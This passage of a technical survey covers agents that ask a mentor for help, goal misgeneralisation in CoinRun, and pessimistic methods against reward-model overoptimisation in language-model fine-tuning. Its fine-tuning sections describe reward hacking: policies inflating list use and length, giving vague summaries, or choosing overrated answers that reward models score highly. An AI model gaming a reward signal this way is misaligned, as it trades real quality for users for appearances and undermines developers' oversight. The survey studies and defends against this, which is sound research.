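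*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets the threshold once, using states that the initial learner visits and the mentor doesn't have to label. The usual guarantee would hold if later states came from the same fixed policy, but the policy changes as it learns. Without that guarantee, the chosen frequency only adjusts how often the agent asks, and a lower target produces more questions.

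Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, keep adjusting the interval while the robot works. The robot puts an interval around its intended action and asks when the interval becomes too wide. After each answer from the mentor, the width changes by

(step size / chance of getting an answer) × (miss − target miss rate)

where "miss" is 1 if the mentor's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.01, a 20 percent chance of an answer and a target miss rate of 0.1, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. One miss in ten answers keeps the width steady. Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever the data, but they note that real deployments are finite.

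In simulation, a robot carried a cup to a goal, and in one episode the mentor began to prefer a different goal. With the new method, the mentor's share of the steps rose at once from about 20 to about 60 percent. With EnsembleDAgger, it stayed near 30 percent, because the states were familiar and the networks still agreed. When the experimenters moved the robot's starting position instead, the new method did about as well as the older ones.

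The 20 percent before the change came mostly from the experiment's design, in which the simulated mentor gave unprompted feedback on a random fifth of the steps. This feedback matters because the interval changes only when the mentor acts, so a confident robot that never heard from its mentor would never find out that the mentor had changed goals.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a physical robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard, with a person steering by remote control. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot asked for much more help than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger, and after retraining it made a more distinct zigzag.

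### The coin that moved

In most of these experiments, the mentor's corrections prepared the agent for the test conditions. But in the CoinRun experiments of Trinh and colleagues, the agent could ask for help only in the test levels, where the coin was no longer always at the far right. By then it had already learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, an error researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

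Each experiment covered 1,000 randomly generated levels. Five triggers used the agent's own action probabilities:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the raw score of that action, before conversion to a probability
- the probability of the action the agent chose
- the raw score of the chosen action
- the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread

The agent asked when its confidence fell below a given percentile of its confidence in training, or when its entropy was unusually high.

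All five triggers improved the agent's performance over acting alone at every deferral rate, even very low ones, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in an unusual place.

The deferral rates suggest that the agent did not detect the change. A threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask on 20 percent of training steps by definition, and the deferral rate in the test levels stayed very close to the chosen percentile. If moving the coin had lowered the agent's overall confidence, the rate should have risen.

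Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map normal observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from that point. One version used the raw image, and the other used the agent's internal features from the layer just before its output. Both did better than the five confidence triggers, though the raw-image version was only barely better.

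Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, significantly outperformed the confidence triggers and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions work because they are spread throughout the level. An agent that asks on a random 10 percent of steps has a 65 percent chance of asking at least once during any ten steps near the coin, where an agent that asks only at the far wall gets no help.

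Two triggers trained directly on the test levels, with the mentor available, show how much better a trigger could be. A designer would not normally have that access. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor alone. One took the raw image as input and had the agent ask on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal features and had it ask on 6.1 percent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where many of the test coins lay.

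Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin, so no trigger built on them can react to it. The second trained trigger complicates this conclusion because it worked very well without being able to detect the coin either. It had learned in training where help is useful. The practical triggers lacked that information and could only respond to signs of doubt or novelty.

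### Why a confident agent can be wrong

The three-action example shows how this can happen. Suppose a lamp was green during all 100 recorded choices and has now turned red, which means that B's reward has fallen to 0.30. Because the lamp never changed in training, it didn't help predict rewards, so training gave the network no incentive to represent it. If the network doesn't represent the lamp, its internal features are the same under either colour, and so are the Q-values, action probabilities, entropy and distance from the training data calculated from them. The agent then picks B as confidently as before and earns 0.30, while a mentor who understands the lamp picks A and earns 0.60.

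An ensemble doesn't help if none of its networks respond to the lamp. A detector that runs on the raw input can detect the lamp, but it also reacts to every other visible change. In CoinRun, the coin takes up few pixels compared with the scenery and the monsters, which may be why the raw-image detector did little better than the confidence triggers.

Random questions don't depend on what the agent represents. If the agent in the example defers on a random 10 percent of decisions, its average reward rises only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33. But the mentor's repeated choice of A is also evidence that something has changed, and an agent that learns from the answers could then ask more often, as Zhao and colleagues' robot did.

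Uncertainty can also be misleading in states the agent represents well. In one of Cai and colleagues' driving examples, the car ahead turned sharply and the mentor judged that it had to intervene, but the ensemble's disagreement did not trigger a request for help. In another, disagreement triggered a request on a curve the agent could already handle.

### Nineteen environments without a consistent winner

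Trinh and colleagues used one game, CoinRun, and one training algorithm. Danesh and colleagues built a broader benchmark, YRC-Bench, which covers three grid worlds, eleven video games and five robot manipulation tasks. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods, and scored each by its reward minus a penalty for asking, averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

The agent has no access to its mentor before the test, so the designer has to choose a threshold without trying it under test conditions. Danesh and colleagues simulate those conditions on the training tasks, where a deliberately under-trained copy stands in for the agent and the fully trained agent stands in for the mentor. They then keep the threshold that scores best. This method requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and they left out environments where they couldn't reproduce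 that drop in performance.

Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule did best, such as always asking or tossing a coin at every step. The most successful methods each came first in only three environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in the simulation, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence triggers significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the original CoinRun study.

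The benchmark's upper reference is an oracle, a trigger trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the mentor present. The table shows the oracle's lead over the best practical method in the environments that Danesh and colleagues discuss individually.

| Environment | Change at test time | Oracle's lead |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (grid world) | Grid grows from 5×5 to 8×8 | Close to zero |
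| LavaGap (grid world) | Larger grid | Close to zero |
| Climber (video game) | Harder levels | Not significant |
| Packing boxes (robot) | New shapes and colours | 13.7% |
| Separating piles (robot) | New shapes and colours | 20.9% |
| Assembling kits (robot) | New shapes and colours | 30.7% |
| Putting blocks in bowls (robot) | New shapes and colours | 35.1% |
| Stacking a pyramid (robot) | New shapes and colours | 40.3% |

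In the packing task, the weakest version of the oracle scored 0.83 and the best practical method scored 0.73. The oracle trains on the test tasks, so part of each gap may be impossible to close without access to them.

Danesh and colleagues also looked for the source of the gap. Choosing thresholds under the real test conditions barely improved most results, except in CoinRun and the game Bossfight. Replacing the threshold rules with networks trained on the test tasks produced substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. In most cases, then, the gap exists because a single threshold on a single score can't express a good rule for asking.

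The oracle also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when given the raw observation than when given only the agent's internal information, so an agent trained to act alone apparently doesn't learn much about when it will need help. The pattern was weakest in the grid worlds, whose observations are simple enough for the agent's features to capture most of what matters.

### Measured rates and proven ones

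These deferral rates look low compared with the theory. Plaut and colleagues' bound for situations with ten dimensions corresponds to asking on about half the steps in a million-step run, and a camera image has thousands of dimensions. SafeDAgger's mentor drove 7 to 11 percent of the time, and the human helping the cable-routing robot performed about 2 percent of the actions.

The practical agents ask less often partly because they have weaker guarantees. The theoretical agents must cope with any mentor in a large class, including one whose behaviour changes abruptly between similar situations. A cloth-folding robot has one human mentor whose behaviour is fairly regular, and no theorem covers the cases in which the robot fails to ask. In CoinRun, the experimenter sets the deferral rate, and the agent doesn't learn from the mentor's answers, so its need for help never declines. SafeDAgger's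 falling deferral rate is closer to what the theory describes.

The moved coin also illustrates the similarity problem that Plaut and colleagues' agents face. The distance Deep SVDD learned from the agent's features didn't reflect the coin's position, even though that position determined the right action.

Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent already use random handovers. The experiments give designers a practical reason to use them too, at least as a supplement. With a penalty of 0.2 per query, asking on a random 1 percent of steps reduces reward by 0.2 percent of the mentor's average, and the agent first asks 100 steps after a change, on average. That may be soon enough to correct a bad habit, but if a single wrong action is fatal, the agent will take it without asking 99 times in 100.

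### What simulated mentors change

Most of these results come from software mentors, which respond immediately and without fatigue. In CoinRun and YRC-Bench, the mentors are also already competent in the changed environment. Zhang and Cho's mentor had access to the exact positions of nearby cars from the simulator, while the agent had only a camera. People are slower and less consistent, and Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated experts may not capture human variability and bias.

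Software mentors make random asking in particular look better than it would with people, because software can take over for a single step without any switching effort. In a run of 1,000 steps, asking at random on 10 percent of them produces about 90 separate handovers, or 180 switches. If each switch takes a person as long as five actions, the burden is 180 × 5 + 100 = 1,000 actions, as much as doing the whole task by hand. A trigger that used the same 100 mentor actions in one continuous stretch would have a burden of 110. YRC-Bench penalizes each deferred step but not each switch, so its scores don't reflect this difference. A random rule for human mentors would have to ask for longer stretches of help, and neither study tested how well that works.

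In other ways the simulations may understate the value of a mentor. In Trinh and colleagues' simulations, the mentor controls one step at a time, so the agent can take a good action from the mentor and then turn away from the coin on the next step. A person would probably keep control until the agent reached the coin. The agent also doesn't learn from the mentor's actions. Trinh and colleagues propose longer handovers and learning from the mentor as future work. ThriftyDAgger has both, and its human supervisors brought the robot to the goal in every assisted test run.

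## Pessimistic rewards and values in language model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences raises the same problem as offline reinforcement learning, with whole answers as the actions and the reward model's scores as the estimated values. Developers can add pessimism when combining several reward models, training a single reward model, training the policy, or choosing among finished answers.

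### How a reward model leads to C

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N answers, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. If the behaviour policy in the running example proposes the answers and the recorded averages serve as scores, the system returns C whenever C is among the N answers.

| N | Chance of returning C | Average score | Average true reward | True reward if scores include the penalty 0.5/√(trials) |
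|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 48% | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 93% | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The score rises while the true reward falls. With the penalty, B has the highest score, so the same search becomes useful. In real models the true reward usually rises before it falls, because most high-scoring answers are good until the search reaches the rare overrated ones.

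The usual protection is the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the average score minus λ times the divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(score/λ). At λ = 0.1, the example's policy picks A 57 percent of the time, B 31 percent and C 13 percent, and earns 0.58. At λ = 0.03 it earns 0.43. It can't earn more than 0.60 at any λ, because any change in λ that raises B's share raises C's share faster. The KL penalty limits the damage here, but it can't distinguish good rare answers from bad ones.

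Language model fine-tuning differs from offline learning in several ways. A developer can sample new answers from the current model at any time, but only the reward model scores them, so the human judgements stay fixed while the answers change. The whole answer is also a single choice. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that adding a token to a text has a known result, so only the reward is uncertain. Penalties therefore don't accumulate from step to step as they do in pessimistic value iteration. Some tasks, such as mathematics problems with a known answer, also supply the true reward, so a researcher can measure exactly how inaccurate a reward model is on them.

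### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of ensembles against reward hacking in language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers. They reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement and trained five much smaller reward models on the result. Then they compared three ways of combining the five scores:

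- the mean
- the lowest score (worst-case aggregation)
- the mean minus w times the variance (variance-penalised aggregation)

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules ended with higher scores than a single reward model on the stand-in for human judgement, by up to about 75 percent with noisy labels and up to about 30 percent with clean ones. Only the mean declined from too much search, and only with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules needed a KL weight of just 0.01 to stop reward hacking, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The ensemble therefore had a negative capability cost relative to a single reward model, partly because it let the experimenters weaken the KL penalty, which lowers performance more than the ensemble does.

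*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion with real preference data. It varied the random seed in pretraining and in the later fine-tuning on preferences. In best-of-N summarisation, summaries chosen with an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's in 90 percent of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and averaged 85.3 percent for single reward models. Coste and colleagues used only ensembles with shared pretraining, which takes less compute but makes the members less diverse.

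Even the diverse ensembles failed where every member made the same mistake. In a dialogue task, about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after fine-tuning roughly half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and omitted numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize. *Helping or Herding?* explains that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in their data, but far from the data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

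The two studies also got different results for the lowest score. Coste and colleagues found that it worked well, but in the later experiments it was generally worse than the other rules, and the mean usually ranked at or near the top. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) suggests that how well the lowest score works depends on the model. The paper compares its own method with each rule on prompts that test helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often the paper's method won outright, so a lower figure means a stronger ensemble.

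| Ensemble rule | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.9% | 47.5% | 38.1% |
| Lowest score | 45.5% | 61.9% | 50.2% |
| Mean minus variance | 50.3% | 56.1% | 49.0% |

Taking the lowest score was the best rule on Llama2 and the worst on the other two, so choosing the most pessimistic rule would not reliably have given the best one.

### One formula for three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single expression. Write r for the score that a randomly chosen reward model gives an answer, and E for the average over reward models. The effective reward of the answer is

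effective reward = −λ × log E[exp(−r/λ)]

The derivation assumes an adversary who can change the distribution of scores to minimise the mean score plus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the new and original distributions. The adversary's best choice is to reweight each score r by exp(−r/λ), which favours low scores. A larger λ discourages changes, so the minimum approaches the original mean as λ grows and the lowest score as λ approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the minimum is exactly the original mean minus the variance divided by 2λ.

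Suppose four reward models score an answer 0.9 and one scores it 0.1.

| λ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 1 | 0.681 | 0.689 |
| 0.1 | 0.261 | 0.228 |
| 0.05 | 0.180 | −0.284 |

This answer still beats one that all five models score 0.6 when λ = 1, but loses to it when λ = 0.1. In the last row, the approximation falls well below 0.1, the lowest score any model gave, because the scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, where the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score. But a variance estimate from five reward models is also poor, with a typical error of about 71 percent.

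The formula shows what each rule assumes, but not that pessimism is right. Hahami and colleagues take a Bayesian average over the uncertainty, without an adversary, and get the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertain answers receive a bonus. The choice between the two formulas depends on how much the designer fears reward hacking. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that minimax arguments alone can't justify pessimism in offline learning.

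For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use one λ for both the adversary and the KL penalty. This leaves one fewer setting to tune, but it can reduce the reward the policy earns. In the running example, we assumed that single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.45, so the variance of each average is 0.2025 divided by the number of trials. With a shared λ, the policy earns at most about 0.62, at a λ near 0.07, because a smaller λ makes the adversary too strong and a larger one holds the policy close to the behaviour policy. If the designer instead keeps the variance penalty for λ = 0.1 and removes the KL penalty, B has the highest score and the policy earns 0.70. Hahami and colleagues allow the two weights to differ, but they report no experiments on either version.

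### Dropping the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested whether a pessimistic reward model can replace the KL penalty. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats the following steps:

1. The base policy writes several answers to a prompt, 64 in the main experiments.
2. The current reward model picks its favourite.
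3. Training lowers the favourite's score relative to an answer from a reference policy, while a second term keeps the model's predictions of the recorded human choices accurate.

This is close to the objective of conservative Q-learning. The second term keeps the reward model from lowering the scores of answers that the data clearly support. Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling with the resulting reward model does nearly as well as best-of-N with any other reward model whose choices the data cover, and that the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

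They then trained policies with 1 billion parameters to summarise online posts. A larger language model judged the summaries against human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PET | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET's capability cost is −33.6 percentage points relative to a learner with no protection, but only −0.6 relative to the normal practice of using an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The second difference is too small to mean much, because PET's win rate in best-of-N sampling varied between 36.6 and 39.2 percent as N changed, with no clear trend. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 against 91.8 on the true reward.

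More surprisingly, the table's KL column shows that PET's best policy moved more than twelve times as far from the reference policy as the ordinary one did, yet its summaries were about as good. Adding the KL penalty to PET lowered the win rate by 4.8 points. Distance from the reference policy is therefore a crude signal of danger, at least at this scale.

Miao and colleagues kept a distance penalty but changed how the distance is measured. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short internal description and discards information that doesn't help predict human preferences. During fine-tuning, they penalise answers whose descriptions lie far from those of the starting policy's answers, taking into account how much those normally vary. They prove that this amounts to pessimism about the reward in the compressed space. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward-hacked were clear outliers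 in that space.

The fairest test of this penalty uses the same reward model with an ordinary KL penalty as the opponent.

| Model | Helpfulness: new penalty wins | KL penalty wins | Harmlessness: new penalty wins | KL penalty wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% | 17.0% | 31.6% | 27.5% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The KL penalty greatly reduced helpfulness but barely reduced harmlessness, so a developer who looked only at safety tests would hardly notice the decline.

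### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method from 2023, trains the policy without a reward model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the base policy. The implicit reward for an answer is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy. This reward can be as wrong as an explicit one about answers that the data covers poorly. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly.

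Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, strengthens the penalty for leaving the base policy. It adds the chi-squared divergence, the sum D from the section on conservative Q-learning, which penalises rare actions far more heavily than the KL divergence does. Write ρ for the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies an answer's base probability, and A for the answer's estimated reward above a baseline that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two methods aim for

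- log ρ = A/λ with a KL penalty
- ρ + log ρ = A/λ with the chi-squared penalty added

If an answer scores 10λ above the baseline, the KL version multiplies its probability by about 22,000 and the chi-squared version by about 8. An overrated answer can therefore do much less harm under the chi-squared version.

Barla and colleagues explain that χPO is guaranteed to compete with any policy the data cover well, but only if the base policy wrote the answers in the data. Often it did not. For example, the answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. Barla and colleagues built a three-action example in which the data mostly contain the best action while the base policy mostly takes a poor one. χPO failed in this example because it treated the best action as uncertain despite ample evidence in its favour.

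Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of χPO because the original code was not available. Their version had a win rate of 39.2 percent on summarisation, against 38.8 percent for DPO, and scored 92.8 on film reviews, against 95.0 for DPO. With DPO as the reference, the capability cost is −0.4 on summarisation and 2.2 on film reviews. The original implementation might do better.

PEPO, the method Barla and colleagues propose, bases its pessimism on disagreement between policies instead of distance. It splits the preference data into separate parts, trains one policy on each with a cautious form of DPO, and gives every answer the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it. Cohen and colleagues' imitator applies the same rule to models of its mentor. With two plausible models in the earlier example, it took A with probability 0.3, took B with probability 0.2 and deferred otherwise.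 PEPO has no mentor to defer to, so it rescales these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. To do this, it draws an answer from one policy, accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree, and tries again after a rejection. It would need two attempts on average in this example, and replies take longer for prompts on which the policies disagree more.

PEPO's guarantee, like that of pessimistic value iteration, depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, which in the running example is always taking B. DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy, which is always taking C. PEPO's proof covers problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, and its bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. Free text has so many possible answers that the bound is too loose to be useful for any real dataset.

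On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 72.7 percent of comparisons with the starting model after one pass through the data, 68.1 percent after two and 69.1 percent after three. Given the margins of error, that could be a small decline or none. A faster version, which combines the policies one token at a time, scored between 65 and 68 percent, three to five points lower than exact sampling. Barla and colleagues used the faster version for their larger experiments because exact sampling was slow. They report that PEPO also beat χPO on the models they compared, using data that did not come from the base policy, and they expect a smaller gap with data that did.

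### Choosing among finished answers

A system can also apply pessimism after the language model has written its answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) add it to best-of-N sampling with a method they call caution. They train a small network on typical answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. The prediction error is larger on unusual answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of it from each answer's score. Online learners have long used the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage exploration of unfamiliar states.

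A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from three benchmarks with checkable answers. GSM8K has school-level word problems, MATH-500 has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard has varied, difficult reasoning tasks. The small network trained only on GSM8K. Each entry gives the best accuracy in percent for any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
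|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

At N = 512, caution scores 9.6 points higher than the reward model alone on GSM8K, 1.6 higher on MATH-500 and 9.3 higher on BIG-Bench Hard, so its capability cost is negative. Using a smaller N would give part of that gain without caution. Compared with the reward model at its best N, caution at N = 512 scores 1.8 points higher on GSM8K, but 1.4 lower on MATH-500 and 6.3 lower on BIG-Bench Hard.

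On the harder benchmarks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most typical answer. This resembles the survival instinct that Li and colleagues found in simulated robots trained on wrong rewards. One of Yu and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the required format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. The penalty measures only how typical an answer is, so it would offer little help on a problem where the model's typical answer is wrong.

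The strength of the penalty mattered less than in the robot experiments. With the penalty's weight ranging from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only), accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 rose from 71.2 percent at 0 to 76.0 at 0.4 and 81.0 at 0.8, then fell to 79.8 at 1. A predictor that was too accurate gave slightly worse results, because it could also reproduce the features of unusual answers and so failed to flag them. Predicting the features of a random network, as exploration methods often do, hardly helped.

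Audrey Huang and colleagues had earlier proposed inference-time pessimism, which applies a chi-squared penalty when choosing among N answers to limit how far the distribution of returned answers can move from the base policy. According to Yu and colleagues, the method has strong guarantees and its performance doesn't fall as N grows, but it seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N because it penalises all unusual answers alike. Xu and colleagues also tried it, but they could sample only 64 answers per prompt, while the original experiments used 8,192. They left the result out of their comparison because it was probably unfair to the method.

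### Learning values for text

The methods so far treat an answer as a single choice. A value-based method treats each token as an action and estimates the return that follows it, which suits long dialogues where an early remark affects the outcome much later. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) applies implicit Q-learning to text and adds the penalty from conservative Q-learning. Its algorithm, ILQL, takes a language model that imitates the data and shifts its token probabilities towards tokens with higher estimated values, instead of training a separate policy.

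The conservative penalty is needed because of this last step. If the Q-function overrates a token that almost never occurs in some context, the shift can make the token likely and ruin the sentence. Conservative Q-learning had difficulty with the simulated robot hand because it had to estimate log Σ exp(Q(a)) from noisy samples. With text, the algorithm can calculate the sum exactly because a language model has a finite vocabulary.

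More recent methods for reasoning tasks estimate values without a Q-function. A*-PO and OAPL, for example, sample a group of answers to the same question, check them, and use the group's rewards to estimate how good each answer is relative to what the model could achieve. They then train the policy to match those estimates. At large scale, an older copy of the model often generates the answers, because generation is slow and training continues in the meantime. As in offline learning, the data are then off-policy, meaning that a policy other than the current one produced them.

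Standard methods correct for this by reweighting the old answers, which can make training unstable. A*-PO and OAPL leave out the correction and often work better. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, offer an explanation. They show that the policy these methods aim for satisfies

log ρ + νρ = A/λ

where ρ is again the factor applied to an answer's old probability and A is the answer's estimated advantage. The number ν makes the probabilities add up to 1, and its value depends on the baseline used in A. With ν = 0 this is the target of the KL penalty, and with ν = 1 it is χPO's target. A positive ν tempers large advantages. A negative ν exaggerates them, and small errors in A can then cause large changes in the policy.

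Shifting the baseline, which is harmless in most reinforcement learning, therefore determines whether the method is pessimistic. Sakhi and colleagues prove that OAPL's formula, as derived, gives a ν of zero or below. OAPL's implementation calculates the advantage with a much larger λ than the one in the penalty, which moves ν back above zero. On this account, the method worked because of that change.

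Their remedy sets A to the answer's reward minus the group's average plus λ, which guarantees that ν is at least 1. For example, suppose the only possible answers are a group of four, one of which is right, with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong and λ = 0.1. The official formula multiplies the right answer's probability by 4.0 and each wrong answer's by 0.0002, so the policy puts nearly all its probability on one sample. The remedy multiplies them by about 3.5 and 0.16, so the policy could still recover if the checker had made a mistake.

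Sakhi and colleagues compared the two versions on mathematics problems using the open model Qwen3-8B. With a weak penalty (λ down to 0.001), the model trained with OAPL's official version lost the variety in its answers and became less accurate, while the one trained with the pessimistic version stayed stable. The same pattern appeared, though milder or more erratic, when the training answers came from a copy of the model up to 256 training steps old. The results are training curves, without a table of accuracies, so they are better evidence that pessimism improves stability than of how many points of accuracy it adds. They also compare the pessimistic version with OAPL's official formula, whereas OAPL's users already run the adjusted one.

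### Conservative first, then online

Developers often fine-tune a model on recorded preferences and then train it further against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious first stage makes the second less safe, contrary to what one might expect.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of λ, then trained each version on GSM8K problems against the average score of three small reward models. The accuracy of the final answers served as the true reward. They divided both the score and the accuracy by their starting values and calculated

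gap = (score now / score at the start) − (accuracy now / accuracy at the start)

Their measure of damage adds up the gap over the run and counts only the steps where it is positive.

| λ in the first stage | Damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative version suffered 4.7 times as much damage as the least conservative one, with most of the increase between the two highest values of λ. Sahoo and colleagues call the perfect ordering statistically significant, but three points fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and they report no repeated runs. Their fitted curve, which puts the best λ at about 1.08, has three adjustable parameters and passes through three points.

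The design also makes the cause hard to identify, because the KL weight in the second stage increased with λ too, so the runs differed in two ways. The reward was the ensemble's mean rather than a pessimistic score, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when pessimism continues into the second stage.

The measure itself has a more serious problem. The gap was negative most of the time, and in the least conservative run it fell as low as −3 million. This could happen if the first batch contained no right answers, because the formula would then divide by about 10⁻⁷ instead of zero. An accuracy of 36 percent in a later batch would then give a gap of almost exactly −3 million. If so, nearly every batch with a right answer produced a hugely negative gap, which the damage measure ignores, and the low damage of the least conservative run could be an artifact of this division. A table of GSM8K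 accuracies would show whether this happened, but Sahoo and colleagues don't provide one.

Their explanation also fits the data poorly. They propose that conservative training narrows the range of a model's answers, that reward models disagree more about the narrowed answers, and that online training exploits the disagreement. Disagreement rose by 16 percent, but the three versions had almost the same entropy before online training (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative version's entropy rose slightly during it. In the mathematical argument in their appendix, entropy increases with λ, which is the opposite of the claim the argument is meant to prove.

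The warning remains plausible because a first stage that stays near the base policy does not improve the reward model that the second stage will exploit. A convincing test would hold the online penalty fixed, vary only the first stage, repeat each run several times and report accuracy directly.

### Which offline findings carry over

The danger of picking the highest estimate carries over most clearly to language models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a longer search against a reward model reduced accuracy from 17.3 to 1.7 percent, a more extreme collapse than in the three-action example. As in robot control, moderate pessimism usually doesn't reduce performance compared with an unprotected learner. The gain over a well-tuned conventional baseline is much smaller because a KL penalty or a sensible limit on N already captures much of the benefit. Here too, the baseline deserves more attention than it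 often gets.

Ensemble members also share errors in language models, where the problem may be worse. Robotics researchers can train each member from scratch, but few language model developers can afford to pretrain five large models, so the members usually start from the same pretrained model and share its blind spots.

Pessimism is easier to tune when answers are checkable, because a developer can measure true accuracy at several strengths of pessimism and keep the best. This isn't possible with an offline learner for medical treatment. For advice, summaries or conversation, the developer needs more human judgements or a stronger reward model, and the stronger model may share the weaker one's errors. In the *Helping or Herding?* experiments, a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models missed some of the reward hacking that an independent judge found.

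The theory of penalties that build up over many steps matters little for single answers, but it would matter for a language model that uses tools over a long task, because the results of actions such as running a program or sending a message are then uncertain.

Pessimism is mostly untested under new conditions. Caution kept some of its value on benchmarks that its small network was not trained on, though mainly by falling back on typical answers. Nobody appears to have repeated Weltevrede and colleagues' experiment with text to see whether a model behaves differently on questions that mean the same when pessimism is stronger for some phrasings than for others. *Pessimism's Paradox* also does not reproduce the drop that Nakamoto and colleagues observed when robots began online training. That drop came from Q-values far below the true returns, and models trained with DPO have no Q-function.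 The natural way to look for it would be to train a value-based learner such as ILQL offline with a higher α, then continue training it online with true rewards.

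## Language models anchored to an imitator, and language models that defer

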